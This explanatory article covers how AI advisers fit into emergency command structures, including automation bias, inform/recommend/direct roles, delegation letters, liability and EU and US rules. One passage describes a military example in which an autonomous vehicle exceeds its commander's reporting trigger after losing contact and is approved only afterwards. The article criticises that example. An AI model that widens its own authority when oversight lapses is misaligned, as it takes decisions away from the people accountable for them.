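# Authority gradients when an AI assistant helps direct emergency response teams

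## How emergency teams are commanded and where AI advice enters

An authority gradient is the difference in perceived standing between members of a team. The term comes from aviation, where it described the relationship between a captain and a co-pilot, but it applies to any team in which some people give orders and others act on them. Rank accounts for part of the gradient, and experience, reputation and a confident voice on the radio account for much of the rest. Software can gain standing in the same way once its users come to expect its output to be right.

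An authority gradient is steep when juniors rarely question seniors. Suppose a commander who can see only the street side of a burning warehouse orders a crew to cut a vent in the roof, and a firefighter up there feels the roof sag. In a steep team, the firefighter may assume the commander already knows, or may not want to delay the job, and so start cutting without reporting the sag. The gradient is flat when it is unclear who decides. In that case the firefighter speaks up at once, but so do two officers with different ideas about what to do. One crew climbs down, another keeps cutting, and the fire grows while the officers argue.

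Emergency services guard against flat authority gradients mainly by deciding before an incident who commands whom. An AI system that advises a commander therefore joins a team with strict rules about who may tell whom to do what.

### The Incident Command System

In the United States, emergency teams are commanded under the Incident Command System (ICS), the standard structure of roles, reporting lines and terms for managing incidents. The incident commander has overall responsibility for managing the incident at the scene and sets the objectives of the response. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) course *IS-0200.c Basic Incident Command System for Initial Response* also describes a Unified Command, in which commanders from several agencies decide jointly at one command post.

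Two groups work directly under the commander. As FEMA describes it, the command staff consists of a public information officer, who deals with the press and public; a liaison officer, who deals with outside organisations; and a safety officer, who advises on hazards and stops unsafe acts. The general staff runs the sections. Operations does the work at the scene, Planning tracks the situation and prepares the plan, Logistics finds supplies, and Finance/Administration handles costs. The structure is modular, so a kitchen fire may need only a commander and two crews, while a large wildfire needs every position.

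Three rules hold the chart together:

- **Chain of command** is the orderly line of authority from the commander down to the crews.
- **Unity of command** means that each responder takes orders from, and reports to, one supervisor. Its purpose is to prevent conflicting instructions.
- **Span of control** is the number of people who report directly to one supervisor. FEMA gives five as the optimum but calls it only a guideline, since hazards, distances and the nature of the task can all change it.

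Juniors can still speak up under this system. FEMA lists asking for feedback and accepting that plans may need to change among a leader's ordinary duties. It also distinguishes passing information from giving orders, which is useful for thinking about AI. Work assignments, requests for more resources and progress reports are formal communication and have to follow the chain of command. Other information about the incident can move freely in any direction. For instance, the leader of the unit that tracks costs may go straight to the head of Planning to discuss alternative strategies, but may not assign work to Planning's staff.

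British doctrine divides command by level. Under JESIP's *Response Structure*, part of the joint doctrine of the UK's emergency services, a strategic commander holds overall authority for an organisation, sets its strategy and allocates its resources. A tactical commander directs the plan that puts the strategy into effect, and an operational commander, usually at or near the scene, controls the crews carrying it out. Each organisation has its own commander or representative at each level, so the fire service's tactical commander does not command the police. An account of an AI advising a British commander therefore needs to specify the service and level, since one incident may have a dozen commanders. Early in the response, the AI may instead be advising the first responders to arrive, who are responsible for tactics until the services have appointed tactical commanders.

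### How commanders decide under pressure

Command doctrine usually describes a decision as a sequence in which the commander gathers information, analyses it, generates several courses of action, compares them and picks the best. Drawing on earlier field research and accident reports, Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* that commanders at real incidents seldom work this way. They rely on the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions. In this model, an experienced commander recognises a kind of fire from the smoke, the heat and the shape of the building, and that recognition brings to mind a plausible course of action. The commander imagines carrying it out, orders it if it seems to work, and considers a second option only if it doesn't.

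This is quick, and in familiar conditions it is often good. Crews who feel extreme heat building may withdraw before they consciously know why. But the method depends on the present fire resembling past ones, and Kern and colleagues point to newer hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries, that many officers have rarely met. Advice would be most useful in those incidents, but commanders also have the least experience to judge it by.

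The timing of advice also matters. Australian guidance by Drummond, Bearman and colleagues, in *The Handbook of Decision Making in Incident and Emergency Management*, describes decision making as moving from orientation (forming a picture of what is happening) through goals and plans to actions, with review throughout. A decision is made when someone commits to a plan. Choosing to attack a fire from inside is one decision, and choosing five minutes later to carry on is another. Advice that reaches the commander during orientation can change which pattern the commander recognises. Advice that comes after commitment can change the plan only through review. It is unlikely to do so, because reviewing takes mental effort that busy people may not have to spare, so errors go undetected. Drummond and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports the current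 plan and explaining away the rest. The handbook has no measurements of AI advice, so applying its account of human review to AI advice is an inference, though a modest one.

The content of the advice matters too. In 2013, firefighters at a fertiliser facility in West, Texas, began a conventional attack on what looked like a structure fire. Ammonium nitrate stored on the site then detonated and killed several of them. Kern and colleagues use the case to show how a familiar pattern can mislead, but they contradict themselves about what the crews knew. They write in one paragraph that the crews had been told of large quantities of ammonium nitrate, and in the next that information about its presence and quantity was not readily available. The difference matters a great deal to anyone designing an adviser, because an inventory on a screen might have changed the crews' minds only if they did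 not know what was in the building. If they already knew, they needed a short warning that this material, in this fire, could soon explode.

Kern and colleagues judge that systems that present a lot of raw information without helping the commander interpret it may add to the commander's mental load. They also report that the officers who run the early phase of an incident still make limited use of digital decision support.

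### Automation bias

A commander with no time to weigh advice can either ignore it or accept it whole. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, makes commanders too ready to accept it. Like the authority gradient, the concept came to emergency response from other fields, chiefly from research on cockpit automation. Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, and a hypothetical house fire can illustrate both.

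A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. Suppose the software matches the address to an old building record that shows no basement, and recommends sending a crew in through the front door. The commander sees smoke coming from vents at ground level, which suggests a fire below the floor, but trusts the record and sends the crew in over a burning basement.

An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. At the same fire, software tracks the air left in each firefighter's cylinder and sounds an alarm when it runs low. One sensor has lost its connection, so no alarm sounds, and the officer no longer calls the crew every few minutes to ask for their readings.

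Omission errors are harder to train against, because there is no bad advice to catch. The fault in the first case was overriding visible evidence, and in the second it was dropping a check that took a few seconds of radio time. Using the software was not itself the bias in either case, since the same conduct would have saved time if the record had been correct and the sensor had been working.

A steep authority gradient makes both errors worse. A firefighter at the front door who also notices the low smoke now has to question both the commander and the computer's matching advice.

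### Inform, recommend, direct

How much harm a wrong output can do depends on what the service lets the AI do with it. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers using categories from the psychology of human teams. These categories include managing others, which means directing or supervising them with authority, and advising others, which means giving expert help without authority over the recipient. FEMA's separation of information from assignments adds a more limited role, which is supplying information.

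When a crew is on the second floor of a burning building, an AI *informs* if it reports that two of them have six minutes of air left. It *recommends* if it advises the commander to withdraw them. It *directs* if it sends "withdraw" to their radios and the service expects them to obey. Only in the last case does the AI have a place in the chain of command. That may conflict with unity of command, the principle that each person reports to only one supervisor, because those firefighters already have one.

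One message can do two of these things at once, as in Hughes and Habli's example of a teammate who classifies an object and also suggests what to do about it. The wording of a message doesn't reliably show which role the AI is playing. "Withdraw from the second floor" is a recommendation on the commander's screen, but it will look like an order on a crew's tablet if nothing shows whether the commander has approved it. If a commander forwards every recommendation unread, the AI is directing the crews, even though the commander is formally in charge. A system can be classified by who receives its output and what that person has to do next.

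The distinction also affects how much we can rely on laboratory evidence. Hughes and Habli found that research on human-AI teaming covers five different types of team, and they doubt that findings carry over freely from one type to another. In one study, a person and an AI checked faces at the door of a restricted building, which is very different from a commander working with an AI adviser while four crews are inside a building.

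### What services use now

Most AI in the emergency services works in dispatch centres and on paperwork. The latest figure for dispatch, which Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December, is that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. It comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure combines centres that use AI on every call with centres that are still considering it, so the share in actual use must be smaller, but it doesn't show how much smaller. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls. They broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

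AI appeals to emergency call centres largely because they are short of staff. In a 2025 survey of 1,379 call-centre staff, cited in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, 74% reported open positions. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, credits AI tools with large drops in the number of non-emergency calls. A Monterey County centre had an average drop of 36%, and at Jeffcom 911 the drop was as much as 40%. A Massachusetts dispatch centre announced in August that it would also use AI for these calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). These uses barely affect the authority gradient because the software isn't advising anyone on how to respond to an emergency. AI that analyses emergency calls comes closer, and Seattle's fire department used it on medical calls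 for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes AI in emergency centres as a decision-support tool for staff in *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025).

The best numbers for the fireground come from a survey of fire chiefs and other senior officers by the Center for Public Safety Excellence (CPSE), a US body that accredits fire departments. Two CPSE researchers, Alex Henderson and Alex Fisher, discussed the results in FireRescue1's *Strategic Scan insights*.

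| Use of AI | Respondents, out of 156 |
|---|---|
| After-action reports | 24 |
| Predictive analytics and fire risk assessment | 20 |
| Fire simulations for training | 16 |
| Early wildfire detection | 13 |
| Incident command and strategy | 5 |
| Fireground accountability (keeping track of crews) | 3 |

By contrast, more than two-thirds used AI to proofread and revise documents. Departments are also trying software that summarises run sheets (the basic records of a call) and drafts the narrative part of incident reports (Varone, 2026, *AI and the Integrity of Reports from Fire Departments and EMS Providers*).

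Five in 156 is about 3%, and the true share could be higher or lower. The respondents came from accredited departments or held a chief officer's credential, and the CPSE Center for Innovation cautions in *Strategic Scan 3* that its surveys do not aim to represent the whole fire service. Such departments may well be ahead of the rest. But CPSE gathered the data in July 2025, according to FireRescue1's *CPSE Center for Innovation publishes first Strategic Scan*, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

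The chiefs also did not seem about to let AI take command at the scene. About 47% planned to adopt AI in operations, but most of them meant work before or after an incident, such as risk assessment and deciding where to put stations. Two chiefs who discussed the survey on FireRescue1's *CPSE Catalyst Podcast* held that AI will never replace an incident commander's "gut feeling", which is roughly what Klein's model describes. Some 40% of respondents said that their local authority gave them access to AI tools, but only 14% of departments had a formal policy on using them.

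It is unclear whether any service already lets an AI direct crews. Henderson and Fisher mention no such case, and everything CISA describes is support for human staff. But the heading "incident command and strategy" is broad enough that its five respondents could all be commanders who asked a chatbot for a checklist, or could include one whose software sends orders to crews.

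## Giving the AI a role in the command structure

Before an incident, an emergency service has to decide who its AI may contact, whether it may send messages unprompted, and who has to act on its output. Four roles cover most of the possibilities: a reference tool that answers when asked, an adviser to the commander, a monitor that may warn anyone, and a director that sends instructions to crews.

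One product can fill several of these roles at once. SustainabilityHQ's *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike* describes a system that the defence contractor Leidos is developing with the chipmaker NVIDIA. In the article's hypothetical gas explosion, the software detects a collapsed building on city cameras, drafts a response plan and sends it to the incident commander to affirm or revise. Firefighters on their way to the scene see a description of the spreading fire on their own devices. The same system is an adviser to the commander and a monitor for the crews. The article describes a design and reports no trial, but its example shows why a department should assign a role to each kind of output rather than to the product as a whole.

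### Answering questions and advising the commander

An AI disturbs the command structure least when it serves as a reference tool. If a tanker is leaking ammonia beside a road and the commander asks how far back to keep the public, the software finds the distance and shows the page it came from. Everyone still has only one supervisor, and the commander can check the answer.

People only ask about hazards they already suspect. At the fertiliser fire in West, Texas, a tool that waited for questions would have helped only if someone had thought to ask how ammonium nitrate behaves in a fire. Typing a question and reading the reply also take time, which the officer in charge during the first ten minutes may not have.

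The AI's role can also drift from reference manual to tactical adviser. A captain who has been using it to look up the rating of a fire door might ask "should we go in?" and act on advice that the commander never saw. A department that chooses to use the AI as a reference manual needs a rule about who may ask it for recommendations.

An adviser offers its view unprompted, but only to the command post. In the Incident Command System, technical specialists already do this job. FEMA's *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019) describes them as people with specialised knowledge, such as meteorologists and structural engineers, who work in the Planning Section or wherever the incident needs them. A meteorologist may tell the commander that the wind will turn at four o'clock, but the commander is the one who moves the crews on the east side, through Operations. An AI adviser in the meteorologist's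 position is compatible with unity of command because the crews still take orders from one supervisor.

The AI's job title needs care because some titles have official meanings. FEMA reserves "deputy" for someone fully able to take over the post, so a department shouldn't call software a deputy commander unless it would let the software command. "Assistant" is an official title for people who work under the safety, liaison or public information officer, so a product called an "AI assistant" could sound over the radio as though it held one of those posts. "Technical specialist" is a closer fit, although software, unlike a structural engineer, can't lose a licence over bad advice.

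The main drawback of the adviser role is that all the AI's advice goes through the busiest person at the incident, who may overlook it or approve it without reading it. Having a planning officer filter the advice first reduces that person's workload but adds another step before anyone acts.

### Warning anyone in danger

A monitor watches for particular dangers and may warn anyone, including a crew whose commander has not seen the warning. This is consistent with the FEMA rules described earlier, which let information, but not assignments, cross the organisation chart freely. The monitor can tell a crew "The temperature above you has doubled in a minute" and leave the crew's own officer to decide what to do, but it can't tell them "Leave by the north stairs", because that is an assignment.

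Warnings and orders are hard to keep apart in practice. A low-air alarm implies an instruction even if the screen shows only a number, and a crew that leaves because of it has changed the commander's plan. If the commander was relying on that crew to protect a staircase for another crew on the floor above, the warning has saved the first crew but exposed the second. Sending the warning to the crew and its supervisor at the same time solves most of this problem. The crew doesn't have to wait for permission to leave, and the supervisor learns immediately that the staircase may be unprotected.

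If a monitor that can address everyone sends a dozen trivial warnings in ten minutes, crews have good reason to ignore the next one. The department therefore has to choose a short list of dangers that justify interrupting a crew, and send all other warnings to the command post. It has to decide separately whether the monitor should also have stop authority, the power to halt an activity without directing what happens instead.

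### Sending instructions to crews

Unity of command usually breaks when the AI acts as a director, sending assignments straight to the people who will carry them out. Suppose the captain of Engine 3 is inside a furniture warehouse, and the Operations chief has told her to hold the south corridor. Her tablet then shows "Move to the north stairwell" because the software has detected heat on the north side.

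She now has orders from two sources. If she follows the tablet, she leaves the south corridor uncovered while Operations believes she is there. If she follows the radio, the software may keep planning as though she had moved. If she gets into trouble, rescuers will have two places to search. Each order might have been sensible by itself, but the danger comes from each source issuing orders without information about the other's.

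A recommendation that bypasses the supervisor of a crew already under orders works much like a competing order, even if it is labeled "advice." The captain still can't tell whether Operations has seen it, and if she ignores it and someone is hurt, she may have to explain why.

A department could preserve unity of command by making the AI director a crew's only supervisor. Humans could then assign work to that crew only through the software, which few chiefs would accept. The alternative is for the software to issue instructions in the Operations chief's name, within limits the chief has set and on a channel the chief can see. This is delegation, and the military has done some of the most detailed thinking about delegating to machines.

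### Delegating execution while keeping command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, start from mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. They propose the same arrangement for autonomous machines, with people keeping command and machines carrying out tasks within set bounds. Under the more familiar standard, "meaningful human control", an operator oversees a system directly and can intervene. They object that constant supervision gives up the speed that makes the machines useful and fails whenever the communications link fails.

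In their fictional example, a commander under fire has to get an unconscious soldier to surgery, and no aircraft can come. An uncrewed ground vehicle offers three routes, one fast and exposed, one partly covered, and one well hidden but slow. The commander picks the partly covered route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and sets two triggers for reporting. The vehicle must report immediately if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

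On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2–3%, so it decides for itself and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks its route, and the detour would add 7%. It sends an update, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

Numerical triggers like these would suit an emergency service, because everyone can tell when a machine has crossed one. The ending is much harder to recommend. Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as proof that the vehicle understood the commander's purpose, but the vehicle gained freedom just when nobody could check it. Radio contact often fails inside large buildings, so a fire service would face this situation regularly and has to decide in advance whether losing contact gives a machine more authority or less. A vehicle carrying a dying casualty may do more harm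 by stopping than by driving on. An AI that tells firefighters where to move is different, because a crew that stops receiving its messages still has its own officer to direct it.

The example is also weaker support for AI direction of crews than it might seem, because the vehicle takes orders from a person and gives none. Hepworth and colleagues cite work by Lushenko and Sparrow, who found US military cadets more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the humans. That finding concerns cadets' willingness to deploy, so it may not predict how firefighters would perform. Still, crews that dislike taking direction from an AI may hesitate over instructions that are only useful if obeyed at once.

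The case for letting an AI direct crews is strongest when relaying a warning through a person would leave too little time to act on it. Suppose sensors show that a roof will fall in forty seconds, and the crew beneath it needs thirty seconds to get out. If the commander takes twenty seconds to read the alert, decide and call the crew, the order comes ten seconds too late. An automatic message sent immediately to the crew would leave ten seconds to spare.

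Even an automatic evacuation signal doesn't require giving the AI general authority over crews. Before anyone enters the building, the commander can decide which reading will set off the signal, and crews can learn what it means. The AI then carries out an order that a human gave in advance. Setting the threshold is still a serious decision, because a false alarm may pull a crew out when it is close to the person it is searching for.

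The military argument applies to some emergency decisions more than others. Hepworth and colleagues identify three features that distinguish military use: the intent to harm, a thinking enemy, and the advantage of deciding faster than that enemy. A fire isn't a thinking enemy, but it keeps spreading while commanders decide. Speed is a strong argument when a roof is about to collapse, but a weak one for choices that commanders make over several minutes, such as where to set up a second water supply.

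### Formal authority and actual influence

An organisation chart establishes formal authority, the right to give orders, but not influence, which is how much someone's view changes what other people do. An AI adviser may have no formal authority and still determine most of the decisions at an incident.

The clearest case is a commander who reads the AI's recommendations off a screen and broadcasts them. The crews hear the commander's voice, so the recommendations carry the commander's rank, even though the formal chain of command hasn't changed. A captain who would have questioned a message on a tablet is less likely to question the commander. She may assume that the commander has compared the advice with conditions at the scene. The commander may be counting on her to object if it looks wrong, in which case nobody checks it.

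Giving a reason with each order, as in "Pull out, the roof readings are climbing," gives the crew something to compare with what they can see. In an emergency, there may only be time to say "pull out", which is another reason for the commander to read the AI's advice properly before passing it on.

Influence can also shift among the people in the team. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, a review of research across many kinds of work, that AI agents can flatten authority structures and redistribute expertise. At an incident, whoever holds the screen would probably gain some authority. A junior planning officer who reads out the forecasts could end up with more say than a battalion chief with twenty years' experience. That might be good if the forecasts are better than the chief's judgement, but the department should at least know it has happened.

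Incident commanders already face a human version of this problem whenever a more senior officer arrives. In FireRescue1's *Are you a command coach or a command thief?*, Kristopher Blume, the fire chief of Meridian, Idaho, distinguishes two ways that officer can act. A command coach gathers information, interprets it, predicts what will happen next, and shares this with the incident commander in private, while a command thief corrects the commander over the radio or gives tactical directions straight to crews. Blume objects to direct orders because they create "a second command system" even when they are technically sound. He adds that command theft is rarely malicious and usually comes from urgency or anxiety.

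Blume is writing about people and relies more on professional judgement than on measurement, but most of his recommendations would also make a decent specification for an AI adviser. In his account, coaches offer projections and triggers. An AI adviser built that way would show "at this rate the ceiling reaches its limit in six minutes" and let the commander decide whether to withdraw Engine 3. Blume also warns that a stream of questions and corrections uses up the commander's attention, whatever the intention. An AI adviser that updates its recommendation every few seconds could do the same, even if only the commander sees it.

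He worries most about learning. Officers who never make the decisions don't develop the judgement to make them, and the department comes to depend on a few experienced people. An AI could make every new commander dependent on it at once, and the department might not notice until the system failed.

The comparison with a senior officer stops working when someone has to take over. A senior officer who thinks the commander is failing can assume command openly. Blume wants the handover to include an announcement of who is now in command, a check of the strategy, resources and safety concerns, and a useful job for the outgoing commander. Software has no equivalent procedure. If it ends up running the incident, it will be because the commander has gradually stopped disagreeing with it, and nobody announces the change. Blume's preference for private advice also has a drawback here, since the crews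 can't tell how much of the plan came from the software.

### Writing a delegation of authority

Under the Incident Command System, a commander's authority comes from agency policy or from a delegation of authority, a statement in which the head of an agency gives the commander specific responsibilities and powers. The statement usually includes priorities, expectations and constraints, and many agencies require it in writing before the commander may take charge. FEMA's sample letter names the incident and the commander, states the hour it takes effect, and makes the commander accountable to the person who signs. It also lists guidance on matters from responder safety to cost, and gives the management team responsibility for tactics within a ten-mile radius.

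An AI can't receive such a letter in the ordinary sense, because it can't be accountable to whoever signs it. The document has to go to a named person and set out what that person may use the AI for. A short one for an AI adviser might look like this:

> **Use of the AI adviser at the Mill Street warehouse fire**
>
> From 14:20 today, Captain Ana Ruiz of the Planning Section supervises the AI adviser and reports to me on its use.
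>
> **Scope.** The adviser may track air supplies, weather and building temperatures, forecast the spread of the fire, and recommend tactics to Captain Ruiz and me.
>
> **Limits.** The adviser may not assign work to crews, order or release resources, or change the incident action plan. It may warn a crew of immediate danger if the same warning reaches the Operations chief at the same time. The warning must describe the danger and its location. The crew's officer decides how to respond. Nobody may pass on a recommendation as an order until I have approved it.
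>
> **Lost data or contact.** If the adviser loses a sensor or its link to the command post, Captain Ruiz will tell me and the Operations chief which outputs to disregard. Lost contact gives the adviser no extra authority.
>
> **Expiry.** This permission ends at 20:00, when command transfers, or when Captain Ruiz leaves her post without a named relief, whichever comes first. Captain Ruiz or I may end it sooner.
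>
> I remain responsible for the orders I give and for those I approve.
>
> *Incident Commander*

The expiry clause is important because it ends the permission when command transfers, so the incoming commander has to decide whether to use the adviser and on what terms. Without it, a new commander could inherit an arrangement that nobody had mentioned in the briefing. The clause on lost contact deliberately reverses the military example.

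Nobody will write this out for a kitchen fire at night. A commander's own authority can rest on existing agency policy, so a department could likewise adopt a standing version that names posts instead of people and makes the first officer on scene the supervisor until someone takes over. This version would have to be stricter than the one above, because the first officer will have no planning staff to check anything.

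### Who answers for the decision

The incident commander answers for the decision. FEMA makes the commander accountable for the overall management of the incident, and under its rules the next supervisor up is responsible for any function until they delegate it. If nobody has named a supervisor for the AI, the commander is therefore responsible for supervising it and may not know it. Lou and colleagues write that an AI can't be entirely responsible for a decision, and that a team that leaves responsibility vague will find it harder to work out whom to trust.

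This doesn't make the commander the only person at fault when something goes wrong. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always precedes the deployment of an autonomous system. In a fire department, that chain would include the vendor who trained the model, the chief who bought it, and perhaps a supervisor who knew a sensor had failed and didn't report it. An inquiry can trace the chain only if the department has kept records. FEMA advises senior officials to log the information they receive and the orders they give, partly for their own protection. With an AI adviser, the log should also record the exact output, when it appeared on the screen, and what the commander did about it.

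### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk and attaches extra duties to them. The label doesn't settle whether a use is lawful under other European or national laws. Annex III of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation working on AI policy, reproduces, includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities among them. It also covers emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of where the line falls:

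| AI system | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords, without classifying the call | Outside the category |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Flags urgent calls in a queue, with a person deciding what to do | High-risk |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to allocate staff | High-risk |
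| Models possible wildfire spread, with no link to dispatch | Outside the category |
| Shows an on-site commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Within the category but exempt |

The guidelines come close to distinguishing informing from recommending. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that keeping a human in charge does not remove a system from the high-risk class, because human oversight changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. It also warns that a general-purpose model can count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. That could matter to an emergency service whose dispatchers have started asking a general-purpose chatbot which call to answer first.

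The law is less clear on an AI that advises a commander on tactics once crews have arrived. On a plain reading, telling a commander where to cut a roof is not classifying a call, dispatching a service or triaging a patient, though sending another engine to the far side of the building might count as dispatch. None of the examples settles whether the high-risk rules cover tactical advice, so an AI whose advice could get people killed may face lighter duties than software that sorts calls. A cautious service would apply the high-risk rules to both.

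The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the human oversight rule, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Those people must also be able to stop the system safely and remain aware of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* page says the organisation using the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

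Of these, authority is the easiest to overlook. A call-taker with an override button has no real authority to use it if their employer disciplines every departure from the software's recommendation. Awareness of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust machines, is also fairly weak protection because it doesn't give anyone time to check the machine's output.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. A system already on the market or in use by then generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public dispatch centre that installs an existing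 product in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

American fire departments mostly have guidance on AI rather than binding rules. In *AI risk management*, Smith and Falkestein-Smith apply the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, to the fire service. They suggest that departments should scrutinize a system more closely the more autonomy it has, and should prioritize life-safety tasks. An AI that directs crews would therefore need far more testing than one used as a reference tool. But the framework is voluntary, and Smith and Falkestein-Smith don't specify how much testing is enough.

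A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, presumed AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services to be high-impact and directed federal agencies to test such systems in advance and keep them under human oversight. It did not bind city or county fire departments. State law varies and is changing quickly, so a local department needs its own lawyer's advice before it gives an AI anything more than a reference role.

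### Whom people blame

Commanders will also think about how a jury or an inquiry might judge them. The experiments on such judgments come from medicine, with members of the public acting as jurors, so applying them to emergency command takes some guesswork.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each person in a representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor receives treatment advice from an AI and the patient is harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting it.

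In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with about 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed but the radiologist had reported nothing. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. The corresponding figures for the missed cancer were about 65%, 79% and 64%.

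A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI lost the support of roughly 14 to 17 more people in every hundred, and one who made the same mistake as the AI gained little or no support. If commanders expect similar treatment, the safest choice for them is to act on any warning that an inquiry might later find in the log. A commander who thinks an alarm is false may evacuate the building anyway.

The incentive may be weaker at a fire than in a radiology department. Bernstein and colleagues tested cases in which the radiologist had missed something real, but did not test the harm from obeying a false alarm. Withdrawing crews unnecessarily can leave someone inside a burning building, and jurors may have little sympathy for a commander who blames the software. Many public responders in the United States also have some legal immunity, so they may worry more about discipline and the press than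 about a jury.

Worse, a commander who expects punishment for rejecting a correct warning may avoid the evidence by leaving the adviser switched off or keeping its output out of the log. A department can reduce that temptation by judging each decision on what the commander knew at the time, and by reviewing decisions to follow wrong advice as strictly as decisions to reject correct advice. It should put this policy in writing before the first bad outcome, while nobody knows whom it will protect.

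## What time pressure does to reliance on AI advice

Putting a person between the AI and the crews helps only if that person weighs the advice before acting on it. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people do this when short of time, mostly with pilots, doctors, students and paid online workers. No published experiment appears to have measured how much firefighters or incident commanders rely on AI. The nearest work from the fire service, Richio's *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support*, examines what firefighters think of such tools, which may differ from how they would use them.

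Experiments give mixed evidence that people in a hurry defer to AI. The results fit better with the idea that hurried people stick to whichever answer reached them first, the AI's or their own. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance on AI, nevertheless treats deference under time pressure as settled and calls the evidence for it "robust".

### Cockpits and a smoke-filled corridor

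In a 1992 flight simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had pilots respond to an engine fire. Some pilots used a traditional checklist, and others used an automated one that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down the good engine even though their instruments contradicted the advice, compared with 25% of those with the traditional checklist.

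Mosier then worked with the psychologist Linda Skitka on a series of flight-simulation studies that introduced the term "automation bias". In one, published in 1998, every airline pilot who saw a false warning of an engine fire shut down the engine, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

Skitka, Mosier and a colleague, Mark Burdick, followed this in 1999 with a study of students doing a simplified flying task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges, a gap that reflects omission errors. The students with the aid also made commission errors, following about 65% of its wrong recommendations.

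None of these studies compared people under time pressure with people who weren't. They show that people over-rely on automation, including trained people who could see contrary evidence, but they can't show how time pressure affects this.

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot lead people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room. A few minutes later, the researchers set off a smoke alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. The robot, now in the corridor, pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back, while a lit exit sign marked the door people had come in through. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it go into the wrong room. In small follow-up trials, a few people even followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture across the doorway.

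The result is alarming, but the participants' behavior in the main trial was more reasonable than retellings suggest. They had no particular reason to think the back exit was unsafe, and a building's managers might well install a robot that knows the best way out. Every participant also faced the alarm, so the trial can't show whether urgency made them follow the robot or whether they would have followed it without an alarm.

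### Experts and volunteers against the clock

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did vary the time. They tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

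Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. The experts crossed that line to agree with the AI in only 67 of the 560 estimates they made with it. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and made a correct judgement wrong in the other 38, which is the 7% rate of automation bias that the paper reports. Nineteen of these 38 errors happened with the countdown and nineteen without it.

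The chance that wrong advice will mislead an expert must be higher than 7%, because the 560 include all the images on which the AI was right and all those on which the expert had been wrong to begin with. On the other hand, some of the 38 may be ordinary inconsistency. A pathologist might estimate 27% one week and 23% two weeks later, crossing the cutoff without any AI advice, and no group judged the images twice without the AI to show how often this happens.

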